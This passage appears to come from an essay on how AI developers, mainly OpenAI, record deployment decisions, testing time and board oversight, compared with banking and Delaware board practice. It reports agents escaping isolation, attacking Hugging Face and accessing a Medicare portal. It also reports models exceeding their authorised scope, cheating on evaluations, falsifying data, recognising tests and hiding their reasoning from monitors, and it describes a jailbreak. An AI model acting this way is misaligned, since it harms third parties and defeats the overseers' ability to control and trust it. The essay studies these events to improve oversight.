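| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the attack | OpenAI's investigators |
| September | OpenAI reports the Medicare access | The Australian government |

The engineers first saw the traffic at least 40 days before the attack. Not all of that time can fairly be counted as a delay in escalation, because the engineers did not know what they were looking at. But restarting the evaluations was another chance to ask what had gone wrong. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI had wiped the message board the agents were using and rebuilt the service it ran on. The agents built a new board within days of the restart.

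The Medicare case is harder to judge from its two dates. If OpenAI noticed the access in June, it took at least two months to tell the government, and the reasons should be in its files. If it noticed it only in September, the report may have been prompt, but OpenAI's monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for months. An examiner would look for the first internal message about the portal before asking anyone to explain the delay.

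No public source seems to give the date when the Safety and Security Committee, or either of OpenAI's boards, first heard about the May traffic or the Medicare portal. The committee may have heard early and accepted the company's response, or it may have learned of the attack on Hugging Face when the public did. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the two dates, which would disclose nothing sensitive about its models.

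Under OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework, staff assess how severe a safety incident is, notify "appropriate internal teams", and consider whether the law requires an outside report. The framework has no rule on when they must tell the board or its committee. OpenAI's internal incident plan may contain one, but the OCC would expect a large bank to have such a rule in writing and to show it to examiners.

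OpenAI has improved its detection since July. When it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That test was favourable because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. An incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

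The process for escalating decisions to the board is still vague. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. A bank's escalation rules would specify which decisions must go to each body, and by when.

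### Can anyone set limits on a risk they can't measure?

Developers can fairly reply that AI risk is still too uncertain for limits like a bank's. Banks have decades of daily prices, while nobody has a long record of attacks carried out with AI. If the number of attackers and the failure rate of the safeguards are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the estimate of expected deaths is uncertain by a factor of 100. A limit based on such an estimate would also be easy to manipulate. JPMorgan's model change roughly halved a risk figure based on far better data, and a developer could probably lower its estimate by more than that with one optimistic assumption about attackers.

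This is a good argument against relying on a single number for catastrophic risk, and may explain why developers prefer descriptions of capabilities, but it doesn't justify having no limits. The Financial Stability Board recognises that a bank can't put a figure on every risk, such as damage to its reputation, but still wants measurable limits, using a qualitative assessment if necessary. And much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026 was easy to count. A company can record how often agents contact a system they should not be able to reach, how long a person takes to respond, and how many hours a run continues afterwards.

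Suppose OpenAI had a rule that any unexplained contact between isolated agents stopped the run and was reported to the head of safety within a day. The traffic in May would have triggered it immediately, and the engineers would have had to stop the run even if they didn't yet understand what the agents were doing.

Such a rule would cause false alarms. If a company starts 1,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 triggers an alarm because of a harmless software fault, it will needlessly stop about one run a day. Researchers would press for exceptions, and after a few months the people who approve restarts might stop checking them first, much as JPMorgan's managers grew used to breaches. A company would do better to choose a few limits it is prepared to enforce, and to give its board committee the full count of stops and restarts, including false alarms.

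## How AI developers decide to deploy a model, and what they write down

An engineer who restarts a stopped run may have only minutes to decide and may write a single line about it. A deployment decision usually takes longer, and several teams write papers for it, so the reasons should be easier to find. But that depends largely on the company's procedure, especially on whether the person who decides has to explain the decision in writing.

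### The papers at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases a deployment decision on two papers. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests for dangerous capabilities and anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help out of the model.

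For a model over a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that would remain. It should note any important limitations of this information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

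"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's recommendation, or decide without hearing from the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for a year at a time and chooses its chair. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require management to bring every decision to either of them beforehand. The committee gained its approval right over safety matters six months after OpenAI published this version, and that may have changed the practice.

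OpenAI could follow this procedure and still produce a file with large gaps. The framework doesn't specify who writes either report. If the team that built a safeguard also writes the account of how well it works, an examiner should read that account more sceptically than one from a separate testing team. OpenAI undertakes to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, but not the chief executive's reasoning or the views of individual members. The chair can settle the group's position alone, so if six of ten members opposed a release and the chair recommended it, the file could contain the recommendation without any record of their opposition.

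Some deployments will have no new Safeguards Report, because OpenAI can rely on an existing one that covers the risk. This is sensible for a company that often releases small updates, but a reader then has to find the older report and check that its assumptions still hold, for example that the model can't use the internet.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasoning for the decision, and any other decisive context. It may summarise or redact this information. The list doesn't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary of it. If the chief executive overruled the group, OpenAI could probably publish an accurate account of his reasons without mentioning that he had done so.

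It is also unclear how well this text describes what OpenAI does now. In May, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of the company's approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. No revised version seems to be public. By November OpenAI was also using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Anyone reading a deployment file from the autumn of 2026 therefore first needs to know which rules applied on the day of the decision.

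### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until February 2026, Anthropic used similar papers but routed them differently. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two made "the ultimate determination". Before deployment, Anthropic then sent the Long-Term Benefit Trust the decision, the Safeguards Report, internal feedback and any feedback from outside experts.

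The internal feedback is the most interesting part of that package because it could show trustees an objection that the chief executive had rejected. But the trust received it after the decision, and version 2.2 gave the trust no veto over a deployment. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the directors. That second route was necessary because the officer both approved deployments and oversaw compliance with the rules for approving them, jobs that a bank would normally give to different people.

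Anthropic now publishes risk reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders could learn more from a risk report than from a system card if the report discusses the company's risks as a whole. But a report that covers several models at once may not correspond to any single decision. An examiner would still need the papers that the decision-makers had when they decided, and should not assume that the steps in version 2.2 still apply under version 3.0.

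Google DeepMind publishes much less about who decides. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that could be responsible. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", perhaps so that the company would not have to rewrite the framework each time it reorganised its committees. An outsider who wanted to see Google DeepMind's approvals would first have to find out which body gives them. In 2022 Toner could ask for the approvals of OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft because she already knew which panel gave them.

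| | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main papers | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Safety case |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and sometimes outside experts | No named body |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
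| Part played by the board | A committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Directors and the trust receive reports and decisions | Not specified |
| What the company promises to publish | Scope of tests, results and reasoning | Summaries of test results | No firm promise to publish test results |

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

In the same study, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The overall score is the average of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating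 them, and governance. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% in those areas, which gave it 33% overall, just behind Anthropic's 34%. The median company scored 18%.

These scores measure written commitments, and practice can be better or worse. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so readers may want to treat that ranking with some caution. The criteria are demanding because they come from industries that have had decades to develop such practices.

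Rules for go/no-go decisions were among the better parts of the frameworks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on this criterion, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75%. A high score means that the framework makes fairly clear who decides and on what basis. A company could still score well if its chief executive could reject every recommendation, or if its rules approved nearly every deployment.

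The study found board-level risk oversight in only three of the twelve companies. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, but Anthropic scored only 25% because its policy named no risk committee, though its directors received reports. The other nine scored 10% or less, and in most of them the chief executive kept substantial discretion. No company scored above 50% for having a body that challenges management's decisions, and seven scored 10% or less. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

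Some of these scores are out of date. Anthropic's scores are all for version 2.2 of its policy. That version scored 50% for its commitment to pause, which version 3.0 removed, so that score would presumably fall. The score for board oversight might rise, but only if the policy gives a role to the safety and risk committee that Anthropic's listing documents now describe. OpenAI has agreed with Apollo that it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, which goes some way towards the promise that none of the twelve had made. But this is a contract with one assessor, and the study counts only what a company puts in its framework.

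### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra is a good test of how much a public record reveals, because the company released the model even though it had put it at the highest risk level in its framework. The framework allows such a release if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so the safeguards might have justified the decision.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* that it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether caused by a malicious user or the model itself, because Astra had reached the critical cyber level. It also tightened its own security, for example by encrypting saved copies of the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

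The main public evidence is the system card that OpenAI released with the model. OpenAI had said in August that it was testing its safeguards more heavily. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. Those evaluations would help show what the model could do, but a reader also needs evidence that the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

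Since OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features, it must at least have distinguished between releasing the model with its full cyber features and releasing it without them. It could also have given the whole model only to testers, or waited. The file should show why OpenAI rejected these alternatives and who argued for them.

Axios also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity. The warning is a clue to how the company weighed risk, since a stricter filter usually blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between two filter settings for a month with 1,000 harmful requests and one million legitimate ones.

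| Setting | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: blocks 99% of harmful and 2% of legitimate requests | 10 | 20,000 |
| Looser: blocks 95% of harmful and 0.5% of legitimate requests | 50 | 5,000 |

The strict setting stops 40 more harmful requests but turns away 15,000 more legitimate ones, or 375 for each additional harmful request stopped. If the decision-makers saw the figures for both settings and chose the strict one, a reader of the file can see roughly what they were willing to give up for safety. The reader can learn much less about how they weighed the risk if they chose the same filter after seeing only the setting that the product team preferred.

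Dissent is the hardest part of a deployment decision to judge from outside. OpenAI's framework doesn't require it to publish objections, so a launch document that contains none could have followed either unanimous support or a bitter argument. In its 18 August statement on the summer's pauses, OpenAI describes new controls in detail and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". It doesn't mention who ordered the pauses, whether anyone opposed them, or what the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee advised.

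The timing also raises the question of whether OpenAI had put its safeguards in writing before it classified Astra as critical. In early August, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 18 August some Astra training was continuing under the new controls, while other work remained paused. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as critical, so the framework did not yet require it to halt development. But when OpenAI classified the model as critical on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), it should already have had the safeguards and security controls for that level in writing if work was to continue.

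By then OpenAI was also telling reporters that the release would come soon, so the designation and the release plan were public on the same day. The staff could have finished both papers in August, and the timing therefore doesn't show that the company decided first and assessed the risk afterwards. An examiner would check whether the Safeguards Report was complete before someone chose the launch date, and whether its conclusion changed after that.

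### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has published far less about its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. In November, OpenAI itself said it was delaying models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

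That sentence gives a reason but no evidence for it. It doesn't specify which standard the model failed, by how much, or what result would allow a release. It also suggests a postponement, which is milder than shelving. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model without tools, or only for tasks in a closed environment, but in its brief explanation it doesn't say whether anyone proposed this, who made the decision, or whether anyone disagreed.

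This imbalance follows from the publication rules. OpenAI's promise to explain itself applies to major deployments, so it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. One reason for this is that a detailed account of how a model escapes its limits could help others misuse it. Another is that companies don't normally disclose the products they abandon. But as a result, outsiders mainly see the decisions in which the company judged its safeguards good enough.

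The GPT-6.1 Astra file could be the more useful of the two to an examiner. Suppose GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in one of every 1,000 test tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra in five. Together, the files would suggest that OpenAI's tolerance, at least on that test, lay between those rates. If the rate was one in 1,000 for both models, something else must have changed. OpenAI might have raised its standard after the summer's incidents, found the newer model's violations more serious, or worried about public reaction. Any of these could justify a delay, but they would reflect quite different ways of weighing risk.

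### A record in five parts

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would have five parts: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary, including who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor so that junior staff could object without risking their careers.

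AI developers have no such supervisor, but a company could start keeping the records on its own. OpenAI already has some of the material.

| Part of the record | Nearest equivalent in OpenAI's April 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report, with no named author |
| Challenge | The Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but not necessarily its members' objections |
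| Decider | The chief executive or his designee |
| Reversibility | No set place in either report |
| Outcome | A review of the safeguards if there is evidence that they are failing |

The question about reversibility would add the most to a deployment file. A company can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to one that others have downloaded. Even with Astra, withdrawing the cyber features would not repair a hospital network that someone had already attacked. If the people deciding had to write down which consequences they could not undo, they might find it easier to justify a small first release.

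Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the term "decision" to cover much more than a launch, including choices about which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because a release may follow hundreds of such choices. Under this definition, OpenAI would have made one record of the advice on 27 June that stopping an evaluation was not required, and another of the restart on 7 July. A file for the next model release would probably have left out both.

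If such a wide definition means that 300 choices before a release each need a five-part record, people will start copying the previous record. Junior engineers will also disagree about which choices are consequential. A company could begin with releases, restarts after a safety alert, and decisions to waive a test. These are few enough to record properly and would have included the restart in July.

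### Writing the record to fit the decision

Managers can decide first and fill in the record later. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log a genuine challenge after the decision, when it can no longer change anything, and the record will still show that someone listened. They therefore require the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the answer. They also require the record to show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge.

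This is a real improvement, but the order of entries alone does not show when the company made its decision. Suppose a company promises its largest customer on Monday that a model will be available on Friday. On Wednesday the head of product asks the safety team for objections. The team raises one, and on Thursday the chief executive answers it in writing and signs the approval an hour later. Every entry comes before the signature, but the company probably made the real decision on Monday, because withdrawing after that would have meant breaking its promise to the customer.

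An examiner should therefore compare the date of the challenge with the date of the company's first costly commitment, such as a contract or a booked launch event. Earlier drafts can also help. If Tuesday's draft called the remaining risk "moderate" and Thursday's called it "low", a new test result or safeguard should explain the change. The date on the final version would not show whether the challenge came before the commitment or whether the risk rating changed between drafts.

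The paper also proposes, as another check, that companies publish how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many were stopped. A company that recorded 40 decisions and 30 challenges but no changes would look as if it were treating challenges as a formality, though it might have settled the serious disagreements before anyone opened a record. Once outsiders count changes, a manager can also accept a minor request, such as rewording a warning label, and report that the decision changed. The figures are useful for choosing which files to read, but they can't replace reading them.

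Naming the person who decided creates another difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, and the same fear could make them write defensively. They propose judging the decision by what people knew and how they treated the warning, not by how things turned out. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the theories they cite don't establish that their measures would work.

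The best protection against self-serving records is a general rule that any claim that a system is safe should state what would show it to be unsafe. For example, a company could write at release that it expects no more than five confirmed cases of serious misuse in the first month, and that it will withdraw the riskiest feature if there are 20. Managers could still set these numbers too high, but they could not change them to fit the outcome without leaving a second version, and a month later anyone with the file could compare the forecast with what had happened.

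## Testing time before deployment as evidence

Managers can write a record to fit a decision, but the dates are harder to rewrite. Calendars, invoices and system logs usually show when managers booked the launch, gave testers access and received the results, and nobody creates those records to justify a decision.

Dates can help a reader check a rationale which states that the chief executive weighed every test result carefully. If the last results arrived on Thursday evening and he signed the approval on Friday morning, he had one night to consider them. Dates can also count in a company's favour. If managers postponed a launch twice so that testers could finish, that is better evidence of caution than a written statement that safety is important.

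### Four measures

Suppose a company decides on 4 May to launch a model on 15 June. On 1 June it gives outside testers a version saved on 30 May, while its staff keep training the model. On 10 June the staff save the version that customers will get. The chief executive approves the release on 12 June, when 30 of the 40 tests in the test plan have results. Staff have repeated six of those 30 on the final version.

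| Measure | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Days of access | From the testers' first working access to the approval | 11 days |
| Share of tests completed | Tests with results before the approval, divided by tests in the original plan | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Version gap | What changed between the tested and released versions, and how many tests staff repeated | 11 days of further training; six of 30 tests repeated |
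| Launches delayed by a result | Launches postponed because of a test result, divided by launches with a serious result | Needs the files of several launches |

The company could truthfully say that testers had the model for two weeks before launch, but a result that arrived on 13 June came too late for the decision. The second measure has to be calculated against the original plan because managers could otherwise drop ten tests in June and report that they had completed 100%. Only six of the 40 planned tests, or 15%, were run on the model that customers received.

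The version gap also includes changes to safeguards and tools, such as new access to the internet, even if nobody has retrained the model.

A company's delay rate is more useful as a share of the models with serious results than as a share of all launches. If a company launches 12 models in a year, gets a serious result for four and postpones one of those four, the rate is one in four, because nobody expects it to delay the other eight.

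### GPT-4o and the 2025 report

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the safety evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

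A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

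The fallback is more informative than the party, because it would have let OpenAI keep the launch date and change the model. That is a sensible precaution if someone has time to recognise a bad result, but the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. To judge whether OpenAI could really have used the fallback, a reader would need to know, to the hour, when the group received the results and when it made its recommendation. Outsiders had even less information, because OpenAI did not publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, more than two months after the launch.

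In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests had become normal. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, but a framework can specify which tests to run without giving testers enough time to run them well.

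### What outside testers had in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers sometimes publish how long they had with a model, so their access is easier to follow than a company's own testing. In 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-4.5 a week before GPT-4.5 was released. Later that year, it had four weeks with GPT-5. It used that time to study a few dangerous capabilities, and did not assess misuse or whether the model reliably behaves as its developers intend (alignment).

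In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of what The Decoder calls a configuration issue. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only the company's word for this.

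A second check probably would not have delayed the launch by much. Even if the new safeguards were ten times harder to break, the same attack would have taken 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one expert's working time. The deployment file should show whether anyone proposed waiting for a second check.

METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, released as a preview in June, but not how long METR had to test it. METR received both the final checkpoint and a version without the usual refusals, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The tested and released versions should therefore have matched, but METR still had no robust result because the model cheated so often by exploiting faults in the tests. METR was estimating how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was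 about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A few more days with the same tests would not have settled which estimate was right.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An examiner would want METR's first draft because it would show what OpenAI knew and when.

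OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of the model, and on two of them could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, given this and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Three days may have been too short to design a test that Astra would not recognise.

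AISI also had limited time with Astra. It found that the model could solve much harder maths problems without writing down its reasoning, an ability that might help it evade the systems that monitor that reasoning. This result made evasion more plausible, but AISI could not complete the tests of monitoring in which Astra acts on its own with tools.

| Model | Outside tester | Published time | Main limit on the result |
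|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | One week before release | Earlier version |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks before release | No tests of misuse or alignment |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI | Six hours to find a jailbreak | No check of the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | None stated | Cheating by the model |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo | Three days | Short window; model often recognised tests |
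| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | "Limited" | Some monitoring tests unfinished |

These figures show that in September 2026 an outside tester could still get only three days with the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. Testing time hasn't fallen steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. The figures are all for OpenAI models, so they can't show whether its rivals give testers more time.

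It is harder to tell how long OpenAI's own testing took. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says it spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and strengthening the safeguards. That is longer than the single week for GPT-4o, but it includes time spent on fixes, and "multiple" does not specify how many weeks.

### Launches that changed after a result

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a delay that followed a test result. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court might also count in the fourth measure, depending on which results, if any, prompted them.

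GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI showed the American government what the models could do before the launch and, at the government's request, first released them to a small group of trusted partners. A test result may have worried officials, or they may have wanted time to prepare for other reasons. Their correspondence with OpenAI would show which, and without it an examiner should not credit OpenAI's testing with the slower launch.

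A test result can also change a launch without delaying it. AISI's jailbreak led OpenAI to alter GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in 2024 the company released GPT-4o without some of its features. A company that tests early may have few delays because it finds and fixes problems before the planned launch. Another could announce an unrealistic launch date and later present the postponement as caution. A count of delays is therefore useful only alongside the date of each test result and a record of what the company did about it.

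### Why a short test may still be a good one

Computers now do much of the testing, which is the strongest reason not to equate a short testing period with carelessness. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It did something similar for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. At ten minutes per task, one person would need about 9,000 hours to check them all, or roughly five years of full-time work.

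The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of those tasks, or about one in 1,600. A team that read 200 tasks by hand would probably have found none, however many weeks it took. The automated method has weaknesses. Software simulated the tools and judged the results, and Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in nearly 10% of the tasks. But the method can find rare failures in a few days that a long manual review would miss.

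The number of days spent on testing also doesn't show how much testing was done. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. About 1,200 such chips could do that work in a week, while one chip would need almost 23 years.

Other tests can't be run much faster. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a web browser without human guidance, it took 29 hours to succeed. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the public version. Extra computers would help less here, because the second attack built on the first. A tester with three days could complete both attacks but would have little time to investigate a surprise.

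A company can sometimes save time by assuming that a model has a dangerous capability before tests confirm it. OpenAI treated Astra as "high" capability in biology as a precaution, and accepted that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards match the assumption. OpenAI also reported ten biological evaluations for Astra, although it was retiring two of them. In 2025 some researchers complained that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons. Anyone repeating that complaint now would have to show that these tests are too weak.

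Small updates may need less testing too. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with more computation, and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could affect the risk. But a product's name doesn't reliably show how much has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach similar to that for earlier Instant models, but GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model the company treated as high capability in cyber operations and biology.

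Two models can also need very different amounts of testing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If the model with weaker safeguards takes an expert two hours, the other takes 80. A tester with three days would easily jailbreak the first but might report no jailbreak in the second, even though one existed. A company that improves its safeguards should give testers more time, or finding no jailbreak will be weaker evidence that none exists than it was before.

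A long testing period does not guarantee proper oversight of deployment either. GPT-4 was tested for six months before release, yet Microsoft reportedly tested it in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Testers can also spend half a year on a model and write a report that nobody with authority over deployment reads.

To tell an efficient test from a rushed one, a reader needs to know why it was short.

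| Possible reason for a short test | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Automation | The same tests as for the last model, run more often, with people checking a sample of the labels |
| Testing of an earlier version | Dated results, a list of later changes, and repeats of the tests those changes could affect |
| A small update | A comparison with the previous model, written before anyone decided to skip a test |
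| Pressure to launch | Tests dropped with no reason except the date, or testers' requests for more time that managers refused |

Requests for more time may be the most useful papers. If Apollo asked for another week with Astra, the reply would show what OpenAI thought it would lose by waiting and whether it expected to learn anything from the extra tests. If Apollo never asked, that would weaken the case that OpenAI had rushed Apollo.

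A company could also check whether short testing schedules affected its release decisions by finishing the missing tests after each launch, on the version it released. Suppose it does this for ten launches with ten unfinished tests each. If none of the 100 results would have stopped a release, the haste probably did little harm, although the true rate of release-stopping results could still be as high as about 3%. If five would have stopped a release, managers would know that some of their approvals had depended on when the results arrived.

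## What board minutes leave out

A test team may want another week before a launch and persuade one director, who argues for the delay at a committee meeting and loses. The minutes may record only that the committee discussed the results and approved the release, which many lawyers would consider good practice.

### From notes to a signed record

The company secretary, who manages the board's meetings and records, takes notes and drafts the minutes. The company's lawyers check the draft, the chair comments, and the directors correct and approve it at the next meeting. In Australia, a company must record its minutes within a month, and the chair of that meeting or the next one must sign them, according to *Final round of Royal Commission hearings*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors. Many companies then destroy the notes and drafts.

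If a committee approves a release on 2 September and next meets in December, its members will agree on the minutes of the September meeting after three months of watching what the model did.

By convention, minutes record what the board received and resolved, not what each director said. AICD quotes an Australian judge who wrote in 1991 that "speeches and arguments normally do not appear in minutes". Lawyers like this convention because minutes can be used as evidence. In Australia, signed minutes count as proof of what happened at a meeting unless someone proves the contrary, as Murphy and Arora explain in *Board papers and board minutes*. A company can often withhold its lawyers' advice from an opponent in court, but Bednall points out in *Internal investigations of highly sensitive issues* that it can't withhold its minutes on that ground. If the minutes record a director thinking aloud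 about a risk, an opponent may therefore be able to use those remarks against the company.

In *ASIC v Hellicar* (2012), the High Court of Australia relied heavily on the board minutes of James Hardie, a building-materials company. The minutes recorded that the directors had approved a draft announcement about a fund for asbestos victims. Several directors denied approving it, and the company's lawyers had drafted the minutes before the meeting. The court still accepted the minutes, partly because the directors had later approved them as accurate.

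Detailed minutes also carry a risk. If a company normally keeps them, a court may infer that an important event they don't mention never happened. Murphy and Arora take this from another Australian case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011). If a secretary records three of a director's four questions, the director could find it harder to prove he asked the fourth than if the secretary had written only "questions followed".

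### When silence counts against directors

Delaware law, which matters here because OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, has the opposite effect. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors of Delaware companies have had a duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They can breach it by never setting up a system for getting information to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Shareholders rarely win these claims, because directors only need to have made an honest effort, even a poor one.

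Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder obtained the company's records, compared what managers knew with what the board's minutes contained, and sued. Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, set out the comparison.

| Board meeting | What managers had by then | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
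| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013 and two more that month | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive tests, and other bacteria far above legal limits | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from a Texas environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, with ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Notice that state health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
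| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall, begun two days earlier | Regulators were looking into the recall, and more information would follow |

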